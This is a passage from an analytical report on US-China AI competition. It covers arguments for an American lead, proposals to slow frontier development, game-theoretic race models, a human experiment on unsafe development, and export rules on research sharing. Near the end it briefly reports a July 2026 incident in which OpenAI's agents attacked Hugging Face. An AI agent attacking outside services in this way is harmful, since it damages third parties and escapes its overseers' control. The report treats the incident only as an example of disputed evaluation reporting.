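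Anthropic still considers model quality the most important area of competition between countries, since better models also drive adoption. American companies' much higher revenue supports this. But the economic argument doesn't justify withholding American AI from most of the world. Anthropic wants the United States to sell as much as possible to other countries and keep only Chinese competitors from catching up. A restriction that also made American models harder to get in India or Brazil would undermine that goal.

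### The power to set the rules

Anthropic argues that the political systems in which people build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for everyone else. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called China the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI and said that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrified him, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Authoritarian rulers' power has always been limited by their need for people to watch and punish others, and Anthropic fears that powerful AI will remove this limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and bulk data collection to control ethnic minorities.

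*ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country. Even Amodei says that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression, and a government can repress its own citizens without threatening anyone else's. This is a fair objection to treating China's political system as sufficient proof of danger abroad, but Anthropic has other evidence. China has sold surveillance technology to foreign autocrats and hacked foreign governments and companies. Repression within China also matters for its own sake. But the surveillance systems in Xinjiang were possible without frontier models, so restrictions today could at most keep repression from becoming cheaper and more thorough.

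A country doesn't need the best models to spread its values. Remler notes that Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to "reflect socialist core values", and that developers abroad take on those assumptions when they build on Chinese models. These models spread because they are cheap and anyone can download them. Beijing also promotes its rules through the United Nations and technical standards, and aims for at least 20 such standards. A longer American lead would do little about this unless it also made American AI more attractive to foreign buyers.

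Even if the United States led in AI, it might not write good rules. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could also empower a would-be dictator at home. Anthropic's argument works best as a comparison, since someone can expect American rules to be flawed and still prefer them to the Chinese Communist Party's. How much that preference matters depends on whether American leaders want rules for AI at all.

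### Room to slow down

The fourth argument appeals even to people who dislike the idea of a race. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposes that laboratories slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But Qian quotes his warning that the size of democracies' lead over authoritarian regimes limits how much they can slow down, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible".

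Suppose American laboratories are seven months ahead and Chinese laboratories keep their current pace. The Americans can then delay their work by a total of seven months before the Chinese catch up, however they spread the delay out. If they halve their pace, the Chinese gain half a month every month and catch up after 14 months, when the Americans are seven months behind where they would otherwise have been. If they slow by only a quarter, the Chinese need 28 months to catch up, but the total delay is still seven months.

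Amodei wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, the same range that Anthropic hopes to lock in. His argument justifies that range better than Anthropic's paper does, although neither text draws the connection. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the restrictions he supports for this purpose, which cover advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, model theft and unauthorised distillation.

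Chinese laboratories learn partly from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat if those models improved more slowly. A seven-month lead would then give the United States more than seven months, and an agreement with Beijing could add more time. In November, Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

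The argument also assumes that the leader will use its lead to improve safety. The idea predates Amodei's essay. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Trump himself opposes slowing down because of China. A government that sees the lead as the goal is unlikely to give up part of it for safety.

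American companies also compete with one another. A company that is a year ahead of China and a month ahead of its nearest American rival can safely slow down by only a month on its own. Amodei therefore also proposes coordination between companies in democratic countries. He says some of this coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that extra time would help safety researchers, because if a race doubles the pace of development, they have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. They also note the common reply that safety researchers need highly capable models to study and may even need them as assistants. Amodei accepts part of this reply. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but makes sense now.

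Abiri questions whether caution slows AI development much. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, as environmental standards did when, in his view, they helped create Tesla and BYD. That may well be true of testing requirements or liability rules, but it can't be true of a deliberate limit on how fast models improve, which is part of what Amodei proposes.

### How far ahead is far enough?

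People in Washington told Qian, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead, so it would be more comfortable slowing down. None of them could say when the country would be far enough ahead. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

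She thinks the fear is more psychological than technical. People who see that Chinese models trail on benchmarks still suspect a hidden advantage in talent, electricity or data, or worry that China is better at commercialising and spreading AI. She asks whether each of these would matter during a slowdown. On talent, she notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025 and that leading Chinese laboratories pay salaries about an eighth of American ones. She doubts that Chinese researchers leaving the United States in larger numbers would change who leads during any slowdown now under discussion.

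Qian's complaint applies less to Anthropic, which at least gives a number, 12 to 24 months. But Anthropic presents that range as what the United States could achieve, not as the point at which it could stop adding restrictions. Amodei wants the largest possible lead, which doesn't set a stopping point either.

It can be rational to always want a larger lead. If every extra month makes a disaster a little less likely, every extra month is worth something, just as more flood protection always makes a town a little safer. But it doesn't follow that every restriction is worth its drawbacks.

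A policymaker who took Qian's objection seriously could set a condition for ending each restriction. Congress might let a control lapse once the lead had stayed above 18 months for a year, but that would be hard to administer because estimates of the lead for the same period range from four to seven months. A rule based on Remler's thresholds might work better. Officials could restrict a particular kind of knowledge until American hospitals, banks and power companies had defences against the ability that knowledge would help create.

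### Is China in the same race?

Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. He said they care more about goals such as efficiency and adoption, and that robots are a key priority. Robotics and similar "embodied" AI are among the key targets of China's new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

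Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and that Washington hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

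There are good replies to this. Chan himself reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI. He also attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital, so those priorities may not show what Beijing would do with more of both. Remler cites President Xi's description of technology as "the main arena of international competition". A country can also build a dangerous hacking system without aiming for AGI. Chan still supports selective export controls and wants the United States to keep an edge in frontier AI.

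Some of the evidence against a race is also out of date. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that the two countries were not racing because governments invested little in frontier systems, researchers moved freely between laboratories and countries, and many frontier models had open weights. Since then, Alibaba has kept the weights of its newest flagship model private, the American government has briefly required licences for foreigners to use Anthropic's models, and the Chinese government has proposed its own licences. Neither side has adopted the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, as Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026, but both have moved towards it.

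The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, regards Amodei's proposal to slow down as part of the contest. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes its description of the plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper also saw the plan as a way to preserve American hegemony and exclude China from governing AI. One newspaper's reaction doesn't show what Chinese leaders would accept, and the two governments do talk about AI. But Anthropic believes that a large American lead would make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety, and the Global Times' response suggests that pursuing such a lead could have the opposite effect.

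Some Chinese fears are much like American ones. Remler reports that Chinese military commentators warned in 2023 that Western AI systems reflect Western political values and could subtly influence their users. Beijing's proposals for governing AI worldwide are based on each state's sovereignty, which Remler considers an extension of the party's control at home. One would also expect such proposals from a government that doesn't want its rivals to write the rules, and Anthropic has the same concern about China.

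People in China also disagree about the effect of American restrictions. According to Anthropic, officials and state media call the chip controls futile, while executives at leading laboratories worry that a chip shortage will leave them further behind.

### Whether racing pays

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They start from a table that proponents of racing might accept. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and an arrow marks each payoff that the philosophers lower. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

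| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **You race** | 4 → 3 | 2 → 1 |

With the original numbers, a country does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. But if both race, each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for both racing because a race makes war, accidents and loss of control more likely, and they lower the payoff for racing alone because a small lead may not bring a decisive advantage.

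The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but under its new payoffs restraint is not yet better. If the other country holds back, racing and restraint both have a payoff of 3. If it races, the payoff is 1 for racing and 0 for restraint. So a country that thought its own behaviour had no effect on its rival would still have reason to race.

Their case therefore depends on the claim that holding back makes the other country less likely to race. Suppose the numbers are real quantities and there is a 90 percent chance that China races if the United States does. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 to the United States, and restraint is worth more only if it cuts the chance of China racing to below 60 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think cooperation has further benefits, which would make restraint easier to justify. They leave open whether losing control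 of AI would be worse than losing to a rival. If it were much worse, racing could be a mistake even against a country that was certain to race.

By their definition, a racing country refuses to slow its own progress and also tries to slow its competitors. Amodei wants the United States to slow both China's progress and its own, so his plan meets only the second part of that definition. Chinese officials can observe the chip controls directly, but to know whether American companies were holding back, they would have to trust the companies or the evaluators inside them.

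## What models of technology races say about sharing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table gives each country only two choices, racing and holding back, so it cannot show what happens when one side shares some of its knowledge with the other. That requires a model in which the lead can grow or shrink. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes one in which teams compete to create the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

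### A race in which safety costs speed

Each team has a capability, a number measuring how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose s = 0.4, there is a 60 percent chance of a disaster, which harms the losing teams too.

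A team that wins and avoids disaster gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival wins and avoids disaster, the team gets 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The last quantity is the lead, D, the difference in capability between the two best teams. (In the inequality earlier in this report, D meant a delay in months.)

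Suppose there are two teams and both know the size of the lead. The trailing team can win only by setting its safety more than D below the leader's, so winning is worth at most s − D to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will therefore undercut the leader if

s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e

The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing, so it chooses D/e, or complete safety if D is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the intermediate steps. The trailing team could try to make the leader choose less safety by dropping all its own precautions, but it would suffer from that choice if it won.

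With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without being undercut. If it chose 0.6, its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4 to the rival, compared with an expected 0.3 from letting the leader win. At 0.4, both options are worth 0.2 to the rival, so it has no reason to undercut.

If the leader shares knowledge that halves its lead to 0.1, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent. The rival is still behind, and its expected payoff also falls, from 0.2 to 0.1, because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster.

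If the exchange also halves enmity, to 0.25, the leader's safety level returns to 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects. Sharing can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether enmity or the lead shrinks by a larger proportion. Withholding involves the same trade-off, so a chip control that doubled both the American lead and Chinese enmity would add no safety.

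Qian's question about how far ahead is far enough also has an answer in the model. Once the lead equals the enmity e, the leader can choose complete safety, and any further lead adds no safety. A team with a lead of 0.6 that faces enmity of 0.4 could give away a third of its lead without reducing safety. Nobody knows how to convert these numbers into months, but the model gives a reason to stop adding restrictions once the lead is large enough, and the lead needed is smaller if the two sides are on better terms.

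### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which teams know every team's capability, only their own, or none at all. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from their formulas.

| What the teams know | High µ, maximum enmity (µ = 2, e = 1) | Low µ, moderate enmity (µ = 0.5, e = 0.5) |
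|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they cannot tell whether it is close enough for cutting corners to decide it. Either of the other two cases can be the safer one. When teams know everyone's capability, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. When they know only their own, weak teams take risks, so the winner does so only if every team is weak, which is rare when capabilities vary widely.

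In 2013, the three researchers thought AI developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which route would work. Today CAISI, Epoch AI and Arena publish comparisons of American and Chinese models. Publishing these comparisons may have made the race more dangerous, but the practice would be hard to reverse, and the researchers also warned that secrecy can get in the way of trust and agreements.

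Wrong information can also do harm. If a leader believes its lead is 0.1 when it is really 0.2, it will needlessly halve its safety level. Someone who accepts the model should therefore worry about headlines that exaggerate how close China is, such as those built on the 2.7 percent figure.

### Openness about what?

So far, sharing has meant anything that reduces the lead. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether it matters what developers share, and judged openness about science and source code, safety techniques, capabilities, and goals separately.

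He was most worried about sharing science and code. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them will be close to the front. That leaves the leader less time to pause for safety work, which is also why Amodei wants a large lead. A leader with close rivals might also lose its place if it adopted a safety mechanism that made its system much slower. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding competitors also raises the chance of disaster, from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five if µ and enmity are both 1 and all teams know one another's capabilities.

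If shared algorithms make compute more important, as Bostrom argues, the United States would keep its lead over China even if it published all its ideas, because it has roughly 16 times as much compute. Bostrom also thinks openness does less harm early on, since ideas published long before advanced AI arrives would probably have spread by then anyway. A developer could therefore publish early and stop later. That advice is harder to follow today if Amodei is right that models may soon reach critical levels of capability.

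Rivals have little assurance that a developer will keep sharing if it can stop at any time. Bostrom thinks a binding commitment to share would reduce the danger of a race, because people who expect to benefit from advanced AI even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. Openness would also make it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI, so someone who fears domination by one company or country more than an accident might accept a closer race.

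He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because feedback on capability is more objective. Outsiders can correct that optimism, and they may also care more about safety, since everyone benefits from it.

The race model does not quite support this verdict. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no separate variable for safety techniques, but one can add a technique that halves the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety. If both teams have it, the leader in the first example can choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4 without falling behind. If only the leader has it, the leader can choose complete safety, because the technique also adds to its lead. A leader would therefore have some reason to keep it secret. But in the model only the winner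 can cause a disaster. If a trailing developer can also cause one, which seems more realistic, the case for sharing safety techniques is much stronger.

Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It gives governments and the public time to prepare, but it may intensify the race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. He generally welcomes openness about goals, plans and governance, because it favours projects whose aims many people support and builds trust between competitors. He would also give rivals a stake in each other's success, for example through joint research ventures or by owning each other's stock. Cross-ownership between leading American and Chinese laboratories is hard to imagine now. Publishing plans and commitments is easier and might lower enmity without giving away much capability.

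### Why the team behind gives its model away

Bostrom asked which kinds of openness would be good for the world. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) ask when a developer would choose openness for its own advantage. They model a race in which each team wants the largest possible margin over its best rival. A team that opens its model gains from outsiders who fix bugs and suggest improvements, and from a better reputation, which helps it hire. Its rivals gain by studying the model and building on it. A team opens its model if its own gain exceeds what the release adds to its best rival's position.

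Suppose the leading laboratory's position is 100, the trailing laboratory's is 92, and either would gain 3 by opening its model. If the leader's release would also lift the trailing laboratory by 5, opening would shrink the leader's margin from 8 to 6, so the leader stays closed. If the trailing laboratory's release would lift the leader by only 1, opening would cut the trailing laboratory's deficit from 8 to 6, so it opens. This is consistent with most Chinese laboratories publishing their weights while the top American models stay closed. It may also help explain why Alibaba kept its newest flagship closed, since a laboratory's release helps its rivals more as the laboratory gets closer to the front.

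The game also shows how a company's interests can differ from its country's. Suppose there is a second American laboratory at position 99, and the leader's release would lift that laboratory by 2 and the Chinese one by 5. The leader opens its model because its margin over its closest rival, the second American laboratory, would grow from 1 to 2, even though its lead over the Chinese laboratory would fall from 8 to 6. If the Chinese laboratory stood to gain 12 instead of 5, the leader would do best with a partial release, about 70 percent of the way to full openness, at which point the Chinese laboratory would have caught up with the second American one.

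These numbers are invented, and Mladenovic and colleagues didn't fit their model to data. They assume that every team knows what it and its rivals would gain from a release, though no laboratory knows this, and they leave out safety. The game makes it plausible that American companies will sometimes want to release models that a government worried about China would rather keep closed, but it can't show how often.

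### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They cite a long line of theoretical work in which competition can encourage risky deployment or too little investment in safety, including a 2024 model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager on uncertainty and information in international races, but they found little direct evidence from real people.

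The experiment recruited 471 people online, and its main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

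The winner risked a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. That maximum should have mattered a great deal. In a nine-round race against someone who always played safe, a player who always chose unsafe development could expect about 109 points if the maximum was 10 percent and only 12 if it was 90 percent. Two players who always played safe would get 59 each.

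Participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would play safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that participants' general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. They added the 10 percent group after seeing that participants did not behave as their original model had predicted.

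The rival's last move predicted choices best. Participants had roughly twice the odds of choosing unsafe development if the other player had just done so. The finding in the paper's title, that participants who had fallen behind took more risks, is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step a participant was ahead. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). But among participants who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, those who were ahead made slightly more unsafe choices.

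Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The players were individuals with a few pounds at stake, and a setback hurt only the player who caused it. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks because they are racing.

If the result about falling behind held for countries, withholding knowledge could make the trailing side more reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a shrinking lead makes the leader less careful. I put more weight on the finding about the rival's last move, which suggests that each side might take fewer risks if it could see the other being careful. That kind of openness gives away little capability.

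### What the models leave out

Both countries have several leading laboratories. Armstrong and colleagues allow for many teams, but in their model each team has the same enmity toward every other team, meaning it minds their success equally. Suppose instead that the leading American laboratory is 0.05 ahead of another American laboratory whose enmity is 0.3, and 0.35 ahead of a Chinese laboratory whose enmity is 0.8. Competition with the Chinese laboratory alone would allow the leader a safety level of 0.44, but competition with the American one limits it to 0.17. Withholding more knowledge from China would therefore not make this leader any safer.

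In the worked example, sharing only lets the trailing team catch up, but Chinese laboratories also publish useful methods. An exchange that adds 0.1 to both sides' capability leaves the lead unchanged, and if it also lowers enmity, both sides can choose more safety. The open-source game lets every team learn from every other, which is one of its advantages over the older model.

The lack of a clear finish line is the hardest thing to fit into these models. Armstrong and colleagues' race ends when one team builds the first AI, and their result assumes that both teams know who is ahead. The trailing team accepts defeat because it knows that it is behind and that overtaking would be too dangerous. But AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, so two countries could each believe they were winning, and neither would then have that reason to give way.

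## Published research, students and scientists

Researchers in the United States and China use each other's published ideas. In 2015, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced residual connections, which every Transformer now contains. These connections let a signal skip past a layer, which makes very deep networks practical to train. In 2021, Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, published rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding each word's position in a text. Google used them in its PaLM model and Meta in its Llama models.

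A more recent Chinese method is DeepSeek's GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Laboratories often train a model by letting it attempt problems and reinforcing its successes. The usual method needed a second model to estimate how well each attempt was going. GRPO replaces that second model with a comparison. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a score of

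A = (r − m) / σ

where r is the attempt's reward, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts are right and a right answer earns 1, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to do what it did in the right ones. DeepSeek published the method in 2024, and Nvidia used it the following year to train its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models.

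American laboratories got these methods for free. The exchange may still be unequal, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure which country gains more from it. But the risk of losing access to methods like these counts against withholding research. If Washington restricted American papers and Beijing did the same with Chinese ones, American engineers would lose access to the next method like GRPO. The export licences that Beijing has proposed would be a step towards such restrictions.

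### People carry what papers leave out

A paper rarely contains everything another laboratory needs. Donovan (2026), in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, retells the physicist Richard Feynman's story about the wartime atomic bomb project. Workers separating uranium at Oak Ridge couldn't tell what was going wrong because they didn't know the physics that researchers at Los Alamos had worked out. Production recovered after Feynman and others persuaded the government to share the physics with them. A foreign laboratory that has only read the paper is in a similar position, and the quickest remedy is to hire someone who did the work.

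A country can also lose an idea by losing the person who has it. Donovan, a former assistant director for research security in the White House science office, gives the example of Erdal Arıkan, who left the United States for Turkey because he could not get support for long-term theoretical work. There he invented polar codes, a way of correcting errors in radio signals. Huawei approached him some years later, built on his work and became the leading supplier of wireless equipment. Donovan overstates this example a little. Arıkan published his codes in 2009, so American companies could read about them too, and 5G networks use them only for control signals and an older American code for data. But Huawei saw the value of his paper before its American competitors did, and no restriction on publishing would have changed that.

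### The Corson report and the directive of 1985

American officials faced much the same question about the Soviet Union. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study, chaired by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, of whether open science was helping the Soviet military. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reported that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, much of it relevant to weapons, but that very little had come through universities and open publication. Most came through intelligence organisations and legal purchases of equipment and data, according to the press report *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks*.

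Six panel members with clearance at the highest level wrote a separate classified memorandum. In the version that the National Academies published, the six reported no concrete evidence tying academic channels to specific losses, though they had no doubt that American openness had strengthened Soviet science in general. The panel also accepted that Moscow had given intelligence assignments to some exchange visitors. Its main concern at universities was the know-how that visitors gain by taking part in a project for a long time.

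It recommended leaving university research free of all restrictions unless the technology met four criteria:

1. it is developing quickly, and the time from basic science to application is short;
2. it has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques;
3. getting it would give the rival a significant military benefit in the near term;
4. the United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with controls as secure as its own.

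The Californian training method from the first section would meet the first criterion and arguably the second. Whether it meets the third depends on what a Chinese laboratory could do with the saved computing power. It would usually fail the fourth, because Chinese laboratories also work on efficiency and publish what they find. A method known only to OpenAI and Anthropic might meet all four, but those are companies rather than universities.

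Even for research that met every criterion, the panel preferred mild measures to secrecy. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from a project but not from classrooms, and it had 60 days to request changes to a manuscript but could not order them. The panel favoured staying ahead through faster research, which it called "security by accomplishment", over "security by secrecy".

President Reagan's administration turned much of this into policy. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as NSDD-189, keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the work, and each agency must decide whether to do so before awarding a grant. The directive allows restrictions under other statutes. *Continuing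 debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum.

NSDD-189 applies to federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it doesn't keep a company's research open. Classification, the directive's method for restricting research, also works badly. Donovan explains that the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have no officials who can classify new information as secret or top secret. They have to refer doubtful cases to other agencies, and he has heard that this almost never happens. A programme manager who thinks a grant has produced something dangerous has no practical way to keep it secret, so officials have relied on checking researchers' foreign ties instead.

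### When a paper or a conversation counts as an export

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, the export rules similarly exempt unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction, whether from a library, an open conference or a public website. The exemption also covers a manuscript that its author has sent to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers in the hope of publishing it. The two exceptions are some encryption software and files that would let a machine make a gun.

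Sanctions on Chinese companies have confused publishers. In May 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which runs journals and conferences, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. It let them back within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* separately exempts unpublished research from export controls, as long as the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on doing so, apart from short checks for patents or a sponsor's confidential information. Once a company or university decides to keep a result private, the controls apply if the result is of a kind they cover. A laboratory can therefore avoid the controls by publishing a result for everyone, including China, but not by sharing it only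 with people it trusts.

The deemed export rule, which covers releases to foreigners inside the United States, applies to technology and source code but not to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), a release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, and the bureau's *Deemed exports* page exempts permanent residents of the United States and naturalised citizens. In practice that gives results like these:

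| Who sees the controlled source code in California | Which country the export is to |
|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a student or work visa | China |
| Chinese citizen with an American green card | none |
| Someone born in China who later became a Canadian citizen, on a work visa | Canada |
| Someone born in China who is now an American citizen | none |

The rule is based on immigration status, so it applies equally to a loyal student and a spy with the same status. It doesn't cover a spy who has a green card.

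The US government has also been reluctant to require licences for deemed exports in the field where it most wants to slow China. When the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports from the new licensing requirements. American companies could therefore show Chinese nationals in the United States technology that they could not send to China without a licence. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), the bureau reasoned that the benefit of employing foreign talent outweighed the risk that some employees would pass technology on. Companies that commented publicly agreed, saying that licences would make recruiting harder and push out experienced staff.

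The inspector general did not dispute the decision, but objected that the bureau had no plan for the risk it had accepted. The bureau relied on companies to limit access to sensitive files and vet their employees, but had no programme for assessing whether they did this well. In August 2024 it agreed to take more precautions. The objection seems right, and inspecting companies' security would be less burdensome than licensing because officials would not have to decide which engineers may stay.

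The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, by contrast, covered the company's foreign staff. In the US-China Business Council's survey *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 35 percent of companies cited delays in deemed export licences. The council is a trade group for American companies that do business in China, so its members have a commercial interest in looser rules.

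### Companies withhold more than the government does

None of these rules prevents American AI researchers from publishing ordinary papers, but their employers increasingly do. In 2023 Google decided that its researchers could publish AI work only after the company had used it in products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which cited the Washington Post. One reason was that ChatGPT appeared to have benefited from Google's papers. That year OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that his company had been wrong to share its research so widely, because very powerful AI would be too dangerous to give away.

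Albergotti's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (2024) described top companies asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing. Until then, technology companies had attracted professors by promising that they could keep publishing, and their papers had fed ideas back to universities. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that the big companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. According to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models had become the least transparent, with little disclosed about their training.

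DeepMind's delays seem to be about competitors in general, but some of its choices have nothing to do with protecting its methods. Researchers told the Financial Times that the company held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A paper about a model's failures teaches a Chinese laboratory little about building a better one, and withholding it mostly hurts customers and safety researchers.

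The same secrecy also affects outside evaluators. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted control over what independent testers publish about their models, because testers might pass trade secrets to competitors. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* (2026) relays the details. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, though it says the evaluators choose their own methods and write their own conclusions. OpenAI says it usually removes confidential information. It also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, though the researchers said their main findings remained. More than 200 scientists have signed an open letter asking for independent evaluation.

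Fear of China therefore explains rather little of what American companies keep secret. They would withhold most of it from one another even if China had no AI industry. This weakens the case for new government limits on university papers. Companies hold most frontier training methods, and a limit on universities would restrict people who, as Albergotti reports from Stanford, often lack the computing power for a doctoral thesis.

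### American and Chinese researchers drift apart

Companies' secrecy affects what researchers can read, and a separate question is whether Chinese and American scientists still work together. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examined nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and 1.2 million other papers that cite them, sorting authors by the country of their institutions.

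Simple counts mislead here because big countries collaborate more with everyone. In 2021 Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France, and Tunisia wrote only 52. But those 52 were almost 15 percent of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 were about 5 percent of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues therefore calculated how many joint papers each pair of countries would write if partners were matched at random, given how much each country collaborates overall. They then expressed the difference as

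z = (observed − expected) / σ

where σ is the typical random variation. If chance would produce 1,000 joint papers, give or take 50, and two countries wrote 900, z is −2. A pair counts as having a significant tie when its z is above +2.

Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant research ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had none with each other. They worked together and cited each other less than chance would predict. The shortfall has grown since 2000, even though the number of joint papers rose. The researchers repeated the calculation in two other ways to check that their statistical model had not produced the result, and found the same pattern.

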